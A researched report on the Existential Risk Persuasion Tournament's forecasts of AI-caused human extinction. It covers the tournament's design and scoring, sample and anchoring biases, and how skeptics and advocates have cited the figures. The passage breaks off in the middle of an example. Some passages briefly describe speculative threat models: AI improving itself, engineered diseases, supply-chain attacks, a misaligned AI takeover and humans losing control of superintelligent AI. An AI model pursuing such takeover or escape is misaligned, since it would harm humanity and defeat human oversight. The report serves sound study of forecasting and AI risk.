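# How skeptics and concerned advocates have used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's AI extinction figures

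## What was the tournament, and what did it report about AI?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June through October 2022. FRI asked 169 people how likely it was that nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. About half were generalists with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in particular dangers. At the end of the tournament, the median generalist put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Writers who doubt the danger and writers who fear it have both quoted these numbers since FRI published them in 2023.

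FRI is a research group run by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, Josh Rosenberg, and the economist Ezra Karger, its research director. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger traced the project to the summer of 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity, and other writers kept citing the table although it held only one person's opinions. The COVID-19 pandemic had also made people ask who had predicted such an event. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what a large group of informed people thought about these risks, found none, and applied for a grant to produce one.

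The organizers recruited both superforecasters and domain experts because each group had a reason to be trusted that the other lacked. Superforecasters are people whom Tetlock's earlier tournaments had identified as accurate over a year or two, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or where the price of gold would go. They know how to handle probabilities, but few of them study AI or nuclear weapons for a living. Domain experts know the subject but mostly have no forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that together they ought to converge on good numbers.

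The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, volunteers whom FRI had screened for relevant work. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with FRI, reverses the two numbers, but this must be a slip, because its table lists answers from 88 superforecasters. Only about 30 of the 80 experts were AI experts, and "domain experts" in the AI results refers to them.

### The four stages

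In spring 2022, Tetlock's team issued a public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, for people who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The team offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Everyone who joined had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each participant also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

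Participants made their first forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with other experts, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next, it merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other on the same online platform. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update its own. Forecasting closed on October 31.

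At every stage, FRI asked participants to explain their forecasts, and each team compiled a "rationale" that summarized the arguments on both sides. This exchange was the persuasion part of the tournament, and by Karger's count it came to more than five million words. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI paid the winners cash prizes.

According to Hadshar's summary of the rationales, the teams argued about AI mainly over whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive in time and whether they would have any plausible way of killing everyone. Those who gave low numbers doubted that the recent gains from building ever larger systems would continue. They also thought extinction would be logistically difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching them. Those who gave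 high numbers replied that there were many possible routes to extinction, such as engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, that AI systems might improve themselves until new routes became possible, and that an attack would need to succeed only once.

The quality of the debate varied. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, recalled an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was no evidence. The two then argued without making progress. In other exchanges, one person pointed out a fact the other had forgotten, and the other changed their forecast.

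### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

A tournament normally rewards people for being right. For the questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030 FRI could do this, and it put grant money in escrow for bonuses under a proper scoring rule. Such a rule is a payment formula that leaves forecasters best off, on average, when they state the probability they really believe. The textbook example is a squared-error penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. If the event happens the penalty is (1 − *p*)², and if it does not the penalty is *p*². The average penalty the forecaster should expect is

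*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the term (*p* − *q*)², and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Honesty pays.

However, the formula can't be applied until the outcome is known, which for a question about 2100 could take nearly eight decades. Karger complained that nobody today cares about a small payment at the end of the century. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to pay or collect. If they survived, the scores would do little to separate the forecasts, because under the squared-error rule the penalty would be 0.000014 for a forecast of 0.38% and 0.0009 for a forecast of 3%, both close to zero.

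Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed a way round this shortly before the tournament. Their idea was to add "intersubjective" measures, which test how well a forecaster predicts the judgments of other forecasters. The one on which they concentrated was reciprocal scoring, and FRI used it in the XPT for questions with dates later than 2030. On each of these questions a participant gave three answers:

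- the participant's own probability;
- a prediction of what the superforecasters would say;
- a prediction of what the experts in the field would say.

The closer the two predictions came to what those groups in fact said, the higher the participant's reciprocal score.

Whether this draws out honest thought depends on whose answer people have to predict. Karger gave the example of guessing what a stranger on a New York street thinks about a hard technical question. A sensible person might just answer 50% and learn nothing about the question. The same person has a reason to work through the problem carefully if they have to predict what a group of careful forecasters will conclude, because those forecasters would do so too.

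FRI's researchers had some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. In an earlier experiment, they divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave all of them short-run questions with checkable answers. One group had no reward for accuracy, one earned money under a proper scoring rule, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. This is decent evidence for short-run questions, but applying it to 2100 is an extrapolation. Hadshar notes that it is unclear whether a link between reciprocal scores and short-range accuracy carries over to long-range accuracy.

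One detail matters for anyone who quotes the headline figures. Hadshar lists the incentives among the XPT's advantages over ordinary expert surveys. Yet Karger told Rodriguez that the report relies mainly on the participants' own probabilities, and those were the answers on which no money rode. So for 2100 the incentives touched the published medians only indirectly, by making people think harder about what others believed. (The participants with the best reciprocal scores also tended to give lower estimates of risk, a finding that skeptics have put to use.)

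### The definitions and the medians

In earlier estimates of AI risk, "catastrophe" had meant anything from a minor problem to human extinction, and FRI spent about six months writing definitions so that participants would be forecasting the same events. This report uses two of those definitions. *AI extinction* means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world population below 5,000. *AI catastrophe* means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period (about 800 million people at the present population).

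Both definitions are based on deaths, so a world in which AI systems permanently took control but left most people alive would meet neither. Ord's "existential catastrophe" is broader and covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His estimate for AI, 10% by 2120, therefore covers more outcomes over a longer period, and Hadshar warns against comparing it directly with the XPT figures.

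These are the final medians from Hadshar's post. The median is the middle answer, with half of the group above it and half below.

| Question | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Domain experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
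| AI catastrophe | Domain experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The gap between the two groups can be measured as the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' or as the difference between the medians in percentage points. The two measures rank the disagreements in opposite order.

| Gap between the groups | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
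| AI extinction, points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |
| AI catastrophe, ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| AI catastrophe, points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |

For 2100, the ratio between the groups' forecasts is larger for extinction (7.9) than for catastrophe (5.6), but the difference in percentage points is almost four times as large for catastrophe. As the forecast date moves from 2030 to 2100, the ratios shrink and the differences in percentage points grow, so writers using the same table could report either that the groups converge over time or that they diverge.

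Karger declined to choose between the measures because each suits a different purpose. The ratio is useful for calculating expected harm. On a population of eight billion, a 0.38% risk of extinction comes to about 30 million expected deaths and a 3% risk to 240 million. The difference in percentage points is useful for keeping a risk below a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling for AI catastrophe is 5%, the superforecasters' 2.13% is under it and the experts' 12% is well over.

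The table also suggests why the two groups' extinction forecasts differ. The experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5.6 times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will cause mass death at all. The superforecasters' extinction median is about 18% of their catastrophe median, while the experts' is 25%. This difference adds a further factor of about 1.4, which fits the superforecasters' doubts about whether a catastrophe would reach the last remote communities. These are only rough comparisons, because a ratio of two medians does not represent any individual forecaster's view.

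### The totals for all causes

FRI asked separately about extinction and catastrophe from any source, and the answers are easy to mistake for the AI figures. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the median expert gave 6% and 20%. These totals are the only probabilities among the main findings in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI's short post introducing the report, which omits the AI medians. Karger correctly quoted the AI extinction figures as 0.38% and 3% early in his interview, but later gave them from memory as 1% and 6%.

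The 6% total comes from experts in every field the tournament covered, while the 3% for AI comes from the 29 AI experts, so the two figures come from different groups. Subtracting the other causes from the total doesn't give the AI figure either. The superforecasters' separate extinction medians for AI, nuclear weapons, diseases and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave when FRI asked about all causes at once.

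Both groups attributed more of their total extinction risk to AI than to any other single source. For catastrophe, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, at 4%, compared with 2.13% for AI. The two groups agreed almost exactly on natural disasters, at about 0.004% for extinction by 2100. Karger inferred from this that the experts did not simply give high numbers to everything, because their estimates matched the superforecasters' for risks with a historical record, such as asteroid strikes.

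### Few minds changed

FRI's announcement reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the prizes for persuasion. The AI estimates did move somewhat, though. Karger gave the first-round medians for extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts (coincidentally the same as the experts' all-cause total), and by the end they were 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, while the ratio fell less, from 12 to 7.9. The superforecasters' median fell, moving away from the experts'.

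Karger put little weight on even this much convergence. The change is statistically significant by conventional standards only if one treats the forecasts as independent, and the forecasters had spent months talking to each other. Public attention to AI safety was also changing at the time, which might have reassured some experts regardless of what their teammates wrote. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, so the first and last rounds did not include quite the same people.

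Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants are ideal reasoners weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

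The first of these observations can be explained more charitably. A person who expects AI progress to start slowly and then accelerate would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, and Karger told Rodriguez that a flat line and an exponential curve look much alike at the beginning. The misjudgment of other people's views is harder to explain charitably.

### What FRI said the figures can tell

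In their post on the AI results, Hadshar and FRI write that it is "unclear" what the forecasts tell us about AI risk. They say the conclusion a reader should draw depends heavily on the reader's prior beliefs about how soon advanced AI will arrive, and on which group the reader expects to be more accurate. They do not claim to know which group that is. Superforecasters earned their record on short-range political and economic questions, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Experts know the field but may be more prone to groupthink.

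They also separate the size of the risk from what to do about it. If nothing can reduce the danger, its probability makes no practical difference, and if the problem gets very little money now, even a low probability may justify spending more. Their own participants made a similar distinction, since both groups generally gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide additional resources among the risks. Hadshar and FRI stated a few things flatly, including that the superforecasters think extinction from AI by 2030 is "really, really unlikely."

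Karger also said that the truth does not necessarily lie between the two groups' figures. Both could be too high or both too low, because there is hardly any research on how well people estimate very small probabilities. For someone who has to use the figures anyway, in a cost-benefit study for example, he suggested running the calculation once with the superforecasters' figure and once with the experts'. If the answer is the same both times, the choice of group does not matter much. If it changes between 0.3% and 3%, he thinks people should be less sure of the answer.

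## How much weight can the two figures bear?

Karger's advice to run a calculation at 0.38% and again at 3% makes sense if the two medians represent the views of good forecasters in general and of people who understand AI. The superforecasters' median comes from 88 answers, but the AI experts' median comes from only 29, all from volunteers, so a few different recruits could have changed it a good deal.

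### Who the experts were

FRI had two analysts independently classify applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. More than 500 people had expressed interest, according to *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of FRI's 2023 report with the 2025 journal article. The language model Claude wrote the comparison for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, and it carries a notice that its content is unverified. Its quotations from the two papers are therefore most useful where other evidence supports them.

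FRI warned in an appendix to its report that the people who signed up do not necessarily represent the experts in their fields. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters told FRI that they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Because so many of the experts came from this background, the 3% figure is probably higher than AI researchers as a whole would give.

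A rough calculation puts a limit on the effect of recruitment. The 42% is for all 80 experts, but if it also held among the 29 AI experts, about twelve of them would have attended a meetup. If those twelve also gave the twelve highest forecasts, removing them would move the median from the fifteenth-lowest of the original answers to the ninth-lowest, which is close to the group's lower quartile of 0.25%. In this extreme case, recruitment alone could account for most or all of the gap between the two headline figures. The real effect is surely smaller, since people who attend a meetup don't always give the highest forecasts. For the superforecasters, the same calculation removes eight people and moves the median by only four places out of 88.

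The lower figure wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and that those who knew least about the subject were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case a broader sample would lower the 3% by adding people who hadn't thought about the question. It could equally be that people who are already worried are more likely to read the arguments. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

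Some participants doubted that the experts were experts. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote in an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes that he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he met, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His impression was that FRI had accepted people with some respectable publication related to AI or another of the dangers. McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, because FRI had divided the participants into teams. If the other teams were similar, the 3% is weaker evidence of specialist opinion than its label suggests, although that doesn't show whether real specialists would have given a higher or lower figure.

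Another participant, commenting on the Astral Codex Ten article, agreed with much of McCluskey's criticism but found that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with the serious critiques of their position. By that account, the 3% is too high. A biology expert wrote in the same discussion that on the AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting." Those answers can't have affected the 3%, which covers only AI experts, but they would have been included in any figure for experts from all fields.

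Some people have also questioned the superforecaster label. One commenter said that FRI had apparently counted them as a superforecaster although they were not one. They also said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member thought human extinction impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. If many participants were mislabeled as superforecasters, the 0.38% partly reflects the views of people without a superforecaster's record. A few would hardly matter, because the figure is a median, and an answer of zero lowers it no more than an answer of 0.3%.

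### Who left before the end

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The counts support these rates. According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal article reports that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, so 17 of the 89 superforecasters and 41 of the 80 experts dropped out.

The commenter suspected that these rates reflected a deeper problem with who chose to take part. Superforecasters are used to spending their evenings on forecasting contests, but this is an odd thing for a working scientist to do, so the scientists who agree to it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. That would raise the 3% figure. The commenter suggested giving participants a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of equally busy academics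 from unrelated fields.

That argument applies both to joining the tournament and to staying in it, and there is some evidence about staying. The headline medians include answers from people who left early. Hadshar's table lists answers from 88 superforecasters, but only 72 finished, so at least 16 answers came from people who dropped out. If AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, about half of the 29 AI experts did not finish.

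FRI also surveyed the participants after the tournament, and 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts answered the relevant question. Their median tournament forecasts were 0.225% and 2%, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. So the people who stayed in touch with FRI were less worried than those who did not. Counting only them would lower the superforecasters' figure by about two fifths and the experts' by a third. The commenter's theory predicts the opposite about who stayed, although it may still be right about who joined.

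### The spread behind each median

The middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, while the experts' median was only 7.9 times the superforecasters'. The experts therefore disagreed with each other more than the two groups disagreed. The groups also overlapped. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, below the typical superforecaster's answer, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. In the raw data, some superforecasters answered exactly zero, while most of the AI experts gave answers between about one in a thousand and near certainty.

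With answers this uneven, the choice of the median over the average makes a difference. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, the next quarter at least 3%, and the next at least 0.25%. Even if every one of them had given the lowest answer in their band, and the last quarter had all answered zero, the average would be

(12 + 3 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 ≈ 3.8%.

The true average must be well above that, because some of the answers were close to 100%. The average is the right number for calculating expected deaths if each expert gets equal weight. In a population of eight billion, 3.8% is about 300 million deaths, rather than the 240 million implied by the median. Using an average would raise the superforecasters' figure too, since a few high answers raise an average but have little effect on a median. FRI probably prefers medians because one or two people who are certain of doom can dominate an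 average.

FRI published 95% confidence intervals for its medians, and some look narrow. One reader of the announcement noticed that, for extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper end was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Another reader pointed out that these intervals reflect uncertainty about each group's median forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

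FRI calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. The method draws a new list of answers at random from the real list, allowing repeats, and takes its median. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This shows how far the median might have moved if FRI had happened to recruit other people of the same kind. In a large sample, the standard error of a median is approximately

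1 / (2 *f*(*m*) √*n*),

where *n* is the number of answers and *f*(*m*) measures how densely they cluster around the median *m*. Nothing in the formula depends on how unsure the individuals are. If all 88 superforecasters had answered 0.4%, and every one of them had added that the truth might be anywhere from one in a million to 50%, the interval would have had no width at all. Rounding has a similar effect, because many people choosing the same round number makes the answers cluster.

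Even an interval of this limited kind has to be wide for the AI experts. The usual 95% interval for the median of 29 independent answers runs from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. The quartiles, 0.25% and 12%, are roughly the eighth-lowest and eighth-highest answers, so the interval may cover most of the range between them.

The answers were not independent either, since teammates had been reading each other's arguments for months. This was among the criticisms in the Unjournal's two evaluations of FRI's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (July 29, 2024) and *Evaluation 2* (August 1, 2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators objected that the intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that FRI had not estimated how far the forecasts depended on one another, and that its way of combining them was not appropriate. They also asked whether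 the choice of experts was reasonable and whether FRI had done enough about bias from dropouts. Addressing the first two objections would widen the range around both figures without raising or lowering either one. *Deep Analysis* found no new statistical tests in the journal article, and less discussion of dropouts than in the original report.

### The estimates participants had already seen

FRI gave participants background material on each question, including other people's published estimates. One reader, citing page 132 of the report, lists seven of these for AI. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The exact list comes only from that reader, but a participant separately remembered seeing Ord's 10% and a similar figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in the question documents. The Unjournal's evaluators also asked whether displaying "Prior Forecasts"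 had influenced the answers.

The worry is anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure of a number to stay close to one they have just seen. The reader who cited page 132 thought that the experts had been afraid to stray far from 5%, and that the superforecasters had been less influenced by it. The participant who remembered Ord's figure had forecast 22%, and suspected that anchoring had instead lowered people's forecasts. In this view, Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates were as pessimistic as a forecaster could respectably be, and people who privately expected worse did not want to sound even crazier.

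An anchor pulls low answers up and high answers down, so both effects are possible. Almost all the superforecasters were below 5%, so the list can only have pulled their answers up, and without it their median might have been lower than 0.38%. The effect on the experts is less clear. Their first-round median of 6% was close to the listed figures, but it moved away from 5% during the tournament and finished at 3%. A quarter of them also gave 12% or more, above anything on the list, so the listed figures can't have been a strict ceiling.

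Older estimates could also influence the forecasts through their methods. One participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's method and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith breaks the danger into a series of steps, such as whether it will become possible to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, and whether people will have strong incentives to deploy them. He estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones and multiplies the results. The participant suspected that this method tends to produce an answer around 5% whoever uses it, because people who can't picture a step clearly give it a middling probability. Six steps at 60% each, for example, multiply to 4.7%.

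Many of the experts would have known these estimates without FRI's list, so removing it from the documents would not have removed their influence. The 3% therefore partly reflects earlier estimates, though nobody can say how much.

### Percentages and odds

In a separate survey, FRI asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and varied how it asked. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, though another reader of the report gives 1 in 30 million. Either figure is roughly a million times lower than 5%.

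The format and the examples both changed in this experiment, and readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One argued that the format accounted for most of the effect, because people usually see percentages between 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and see odds mostly in connection with lotteries. Another thought the examples mattered more and proposed a test in which some people would answer in percentages after seeing tiny ones, such as the 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and others would answer in odds after seeing ordinary ones, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

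An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were more fluent with probabilities than the public. The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the experts' 3% would have become 0.0003% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would have become 0.00038%. Both risks would then be minute, and the gap between the groups would have almost disappeared.

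That is a hypothetical, and the tournament's data give some reason to doubt it for the superforecasters. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, and they gave it in the percentage format, so they were not limiting themselves to numbers between 1 and 99. The experts' median for 2030 was 0.02%, so they used small numbers too, though less freely. If the percentage format did distort the headline figures, it raised both of them, and probably raised the experts' more. But the odds format is no more neutral, because a list of very rare events can lower people's answers just as a scale of 1 to 100 can raise them.

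One of FRI's follow-up results also compares answers to differently worded questions. In the survey after the tournament, FRI asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the experts put it at 6%. FRI compared these figures with the same people's tournament forecasts of 0.225% and 2%, and concluded that the superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples once AGI is assumed. However, the tournament forecasts were for extinction caused by AI, whereas the survey asked about human extinction without naming a cause. The two groups' tournament medians for extinction from *all* causes were already 1% and 6%.

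The respondents may well have had AI in mind, since the question began with it, and assuming AGI very likely made some difference to their answers. Still, part of the increase could come from the change of question. A passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten makes an even looser comparison, between the 1% and the full group's 0.38%, because the people differ as well as the question.

### Why the debate did not close the gap

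Debate could have corrected for a lopsided sample or a misleading anchor, but neither side persuaded the other, so the final medians still depend heavily on the opinions participants arrived with.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in general looked for confirmation of what they already believed, but their two supporting findings concern only the strongest believers in AI risk. If only that side did this, the 3% is too high and the 0.38% is unaffected. If both sides did, each figure is too close to its group's initial estimate.

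Participants gave more mundane explanations. McCluskey complained that FRI had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. FRI asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would rather have spent the time on the few points that mattered most for AI, such as how suddenly systems would go from human to superhuman ability. He said the discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, but it went on for nearly three months. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. A third doubted that anyone changes their mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls.

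McCluskey did describe one success. A teammate thought AI would have great trouble understanding cause and effect, but came to see the problem as possibly solvable after McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes. Still, McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other objections he never got round to stating. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful AI would become this century, and many superforecasters had seen enough earlier hype to discount the recent progress.

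There may also have been too little evidence for any debate to settle the disagreement. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, checked whether the participants had been careless and concluded that they had not. He estimated from centuries of records that the chance of a natural plague by 2100 was around 20%. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he thought both were reasonable after allowing for better medicine. The groups also largely agreed about global warming, but they disagreed about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war and an AI catastrophe.

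In March 2022, before the tournament opened, its organizers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing usable forecasts of existential risk, partly because it is hard to find good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome. The journal article also acknowledges that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to anticipate unprecedented events.

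If the quotations in *Deep Analysis* are accurate, Karger and his colleagues now think one of their own design choices may have been a mistake. They modeled the tournament on the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer, but they did not guarantee anonymity after the first stage. They reason that people find it easier to change their minds in private than after taking a public position. One participant remembered teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames," so the pressure to stick to a public position can't have been equal for everyone. If that pressure kept the figures apart, private revision would have raised the 0.38% and lowered the 3%. But the superforecasters' median fell during the tournament, and it is at least as likely that private revision would have lowered it further.

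## How have skeptics used the figures?

People who doubt that AI will cause human extinction have drawn two different arguments from the tournament. Some argue that the superforecasters have the better record, so 0.38% is the figure to believe. Others argue that if careful people can debate for months and the groups still end up at 0.38% and 3%, nobody knows how to produce a reliable number, and governments shouldn't act on such estimates. These arguments conflict, since the superforecasters' figure can't be both good and nearly worthless, but the most detailed skeptical essay on the figures makes both.

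### Deferring to the better forecasters

TeddyW's *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* (2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by mid-July, argues in three sentences for deferring to superforecasters. It gives the median estimates of both superforecasters and experts, although it puts the experts' at 3.9% instead of 3%. According to TeddyW, Tetlock's earlier results show that domain experts are not very good at prediction and that superforecasters are significantly better, so "We should all revise our views on AI xrisk."

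One reader replied that some excellent forecasters gave much higher numbers. In September 2022, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this doesn't directly contradict the 0.38% figure, but anyone who wants to defer to good forecasters still has to decide which ones. Another user replied sarcastically that perhaps the reader's sampling techniques were better than Tetlock's. That was a fair criticism of someone who had picked a favorite group, although FRI's superforecasters were volunteers too.

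A commenter in the same thread tried to explain away the experts' higher figure by claiming that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger. Someone replied that AI developers have just as strong an incentive to play it down, so the same reasoning could discredit a low figure.

Wash Park Prophet's blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (21 July 2023) takes the same view of the two groups but reaches a milder conclusion. The blogger trusts superforecasters because of their record but calls AI "a genuine concern that ranks high on the threat list." The post leads with the superforecasters' totals for all causes, 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, rather than either AI median, and notes that the experts and the public gave higher numbers.

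A skeptic who uses the superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI to argue that AI deserves little attention is ignoring the superforecasters' own priorities. They generally put AI first when FRI asked them to divide resources among the risks. Hadshar records one exception, from after the tournament. When they divided a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

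After the Forecasting Research Institute published a second study, skeptics kept arguing that we should defer to superforecasters, at least partially, on existential risk because they have beaten the experts elsewhere. *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, presents this argument in order to reject it. The participants cite 0.4%, which they call a mean although it is the rounded median, and 0.12%, which comes from a group that the institute had assembled because its members were skeptical. They do not give the experts' 3% for comparison. One participant considers the low figures so unserious that the superforecasters can't really have been answering the question.

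*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another skeptical post, cites Tetlock's earlier research rather than the tournament's medians. Its author writes that experts consistently overestimate the risks in their own field, and that forecasts lose accuracy so quickly that they are almost useless to policymakers beyond about five years. If the second claim is right, it counts against the superforecasters' forecasts for 2100 as much as anyone else's.

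### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case that such forecasts are unreliable. Karger commented on a draft of the essay. They object to governments using forecasts of AI extinction, but not to forecasting it as an academic exercise or to companies using the forecasts privately.

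Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is partly political. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously. Restricting the open release of AI models burdens people who would benefit from them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that does so owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject. They see only three ways a forecaster could supply one.

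The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change the answer by 20%. The choice is harder in geopolitics, but Tetlock argued that even Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done, could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. For AI extinction, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

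Forecasters can also reason from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid hit the Earth hard enough to threaten civilization, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated when computers will match the human brain by assuming how many calculations a brain performs, but those estimates don't cover whether people would lose control of such a machine.

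Narayanan and Kapoor call the XPT the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but use it as their main evidence that forecasters' own judgment fails on AI extinction risk. They give the medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, with the quartiles, and observe that the AI experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower one. Comparing opposite quartiles makes the spread look as wide as possible, but the estimates do vary widely. They also read the participants' rationales and found no quantitative models of how advanced AI would lead to disaster. Instead, they found speculation that anyone might have offered, such as that an AI would cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident.

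They then list reasons why such judgments might be too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and giving a high estimate has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show their commitment. They suspect the forecasting community of a similar bias because it overlaps with effective altruism. The XPT only weakly supports this suspicion, since far fewer of its superforecasters than of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup.

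They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom based on a high estimate have the burden of defending it. That is a reasonable political position, but it means their list can't show whether the figures are too high or too low.

### Could a track record reveal inflated estimates of rare events?

A forecaster who can't explain a number might point to a good track record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ordinary scoring can hardly detect people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives even a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance.

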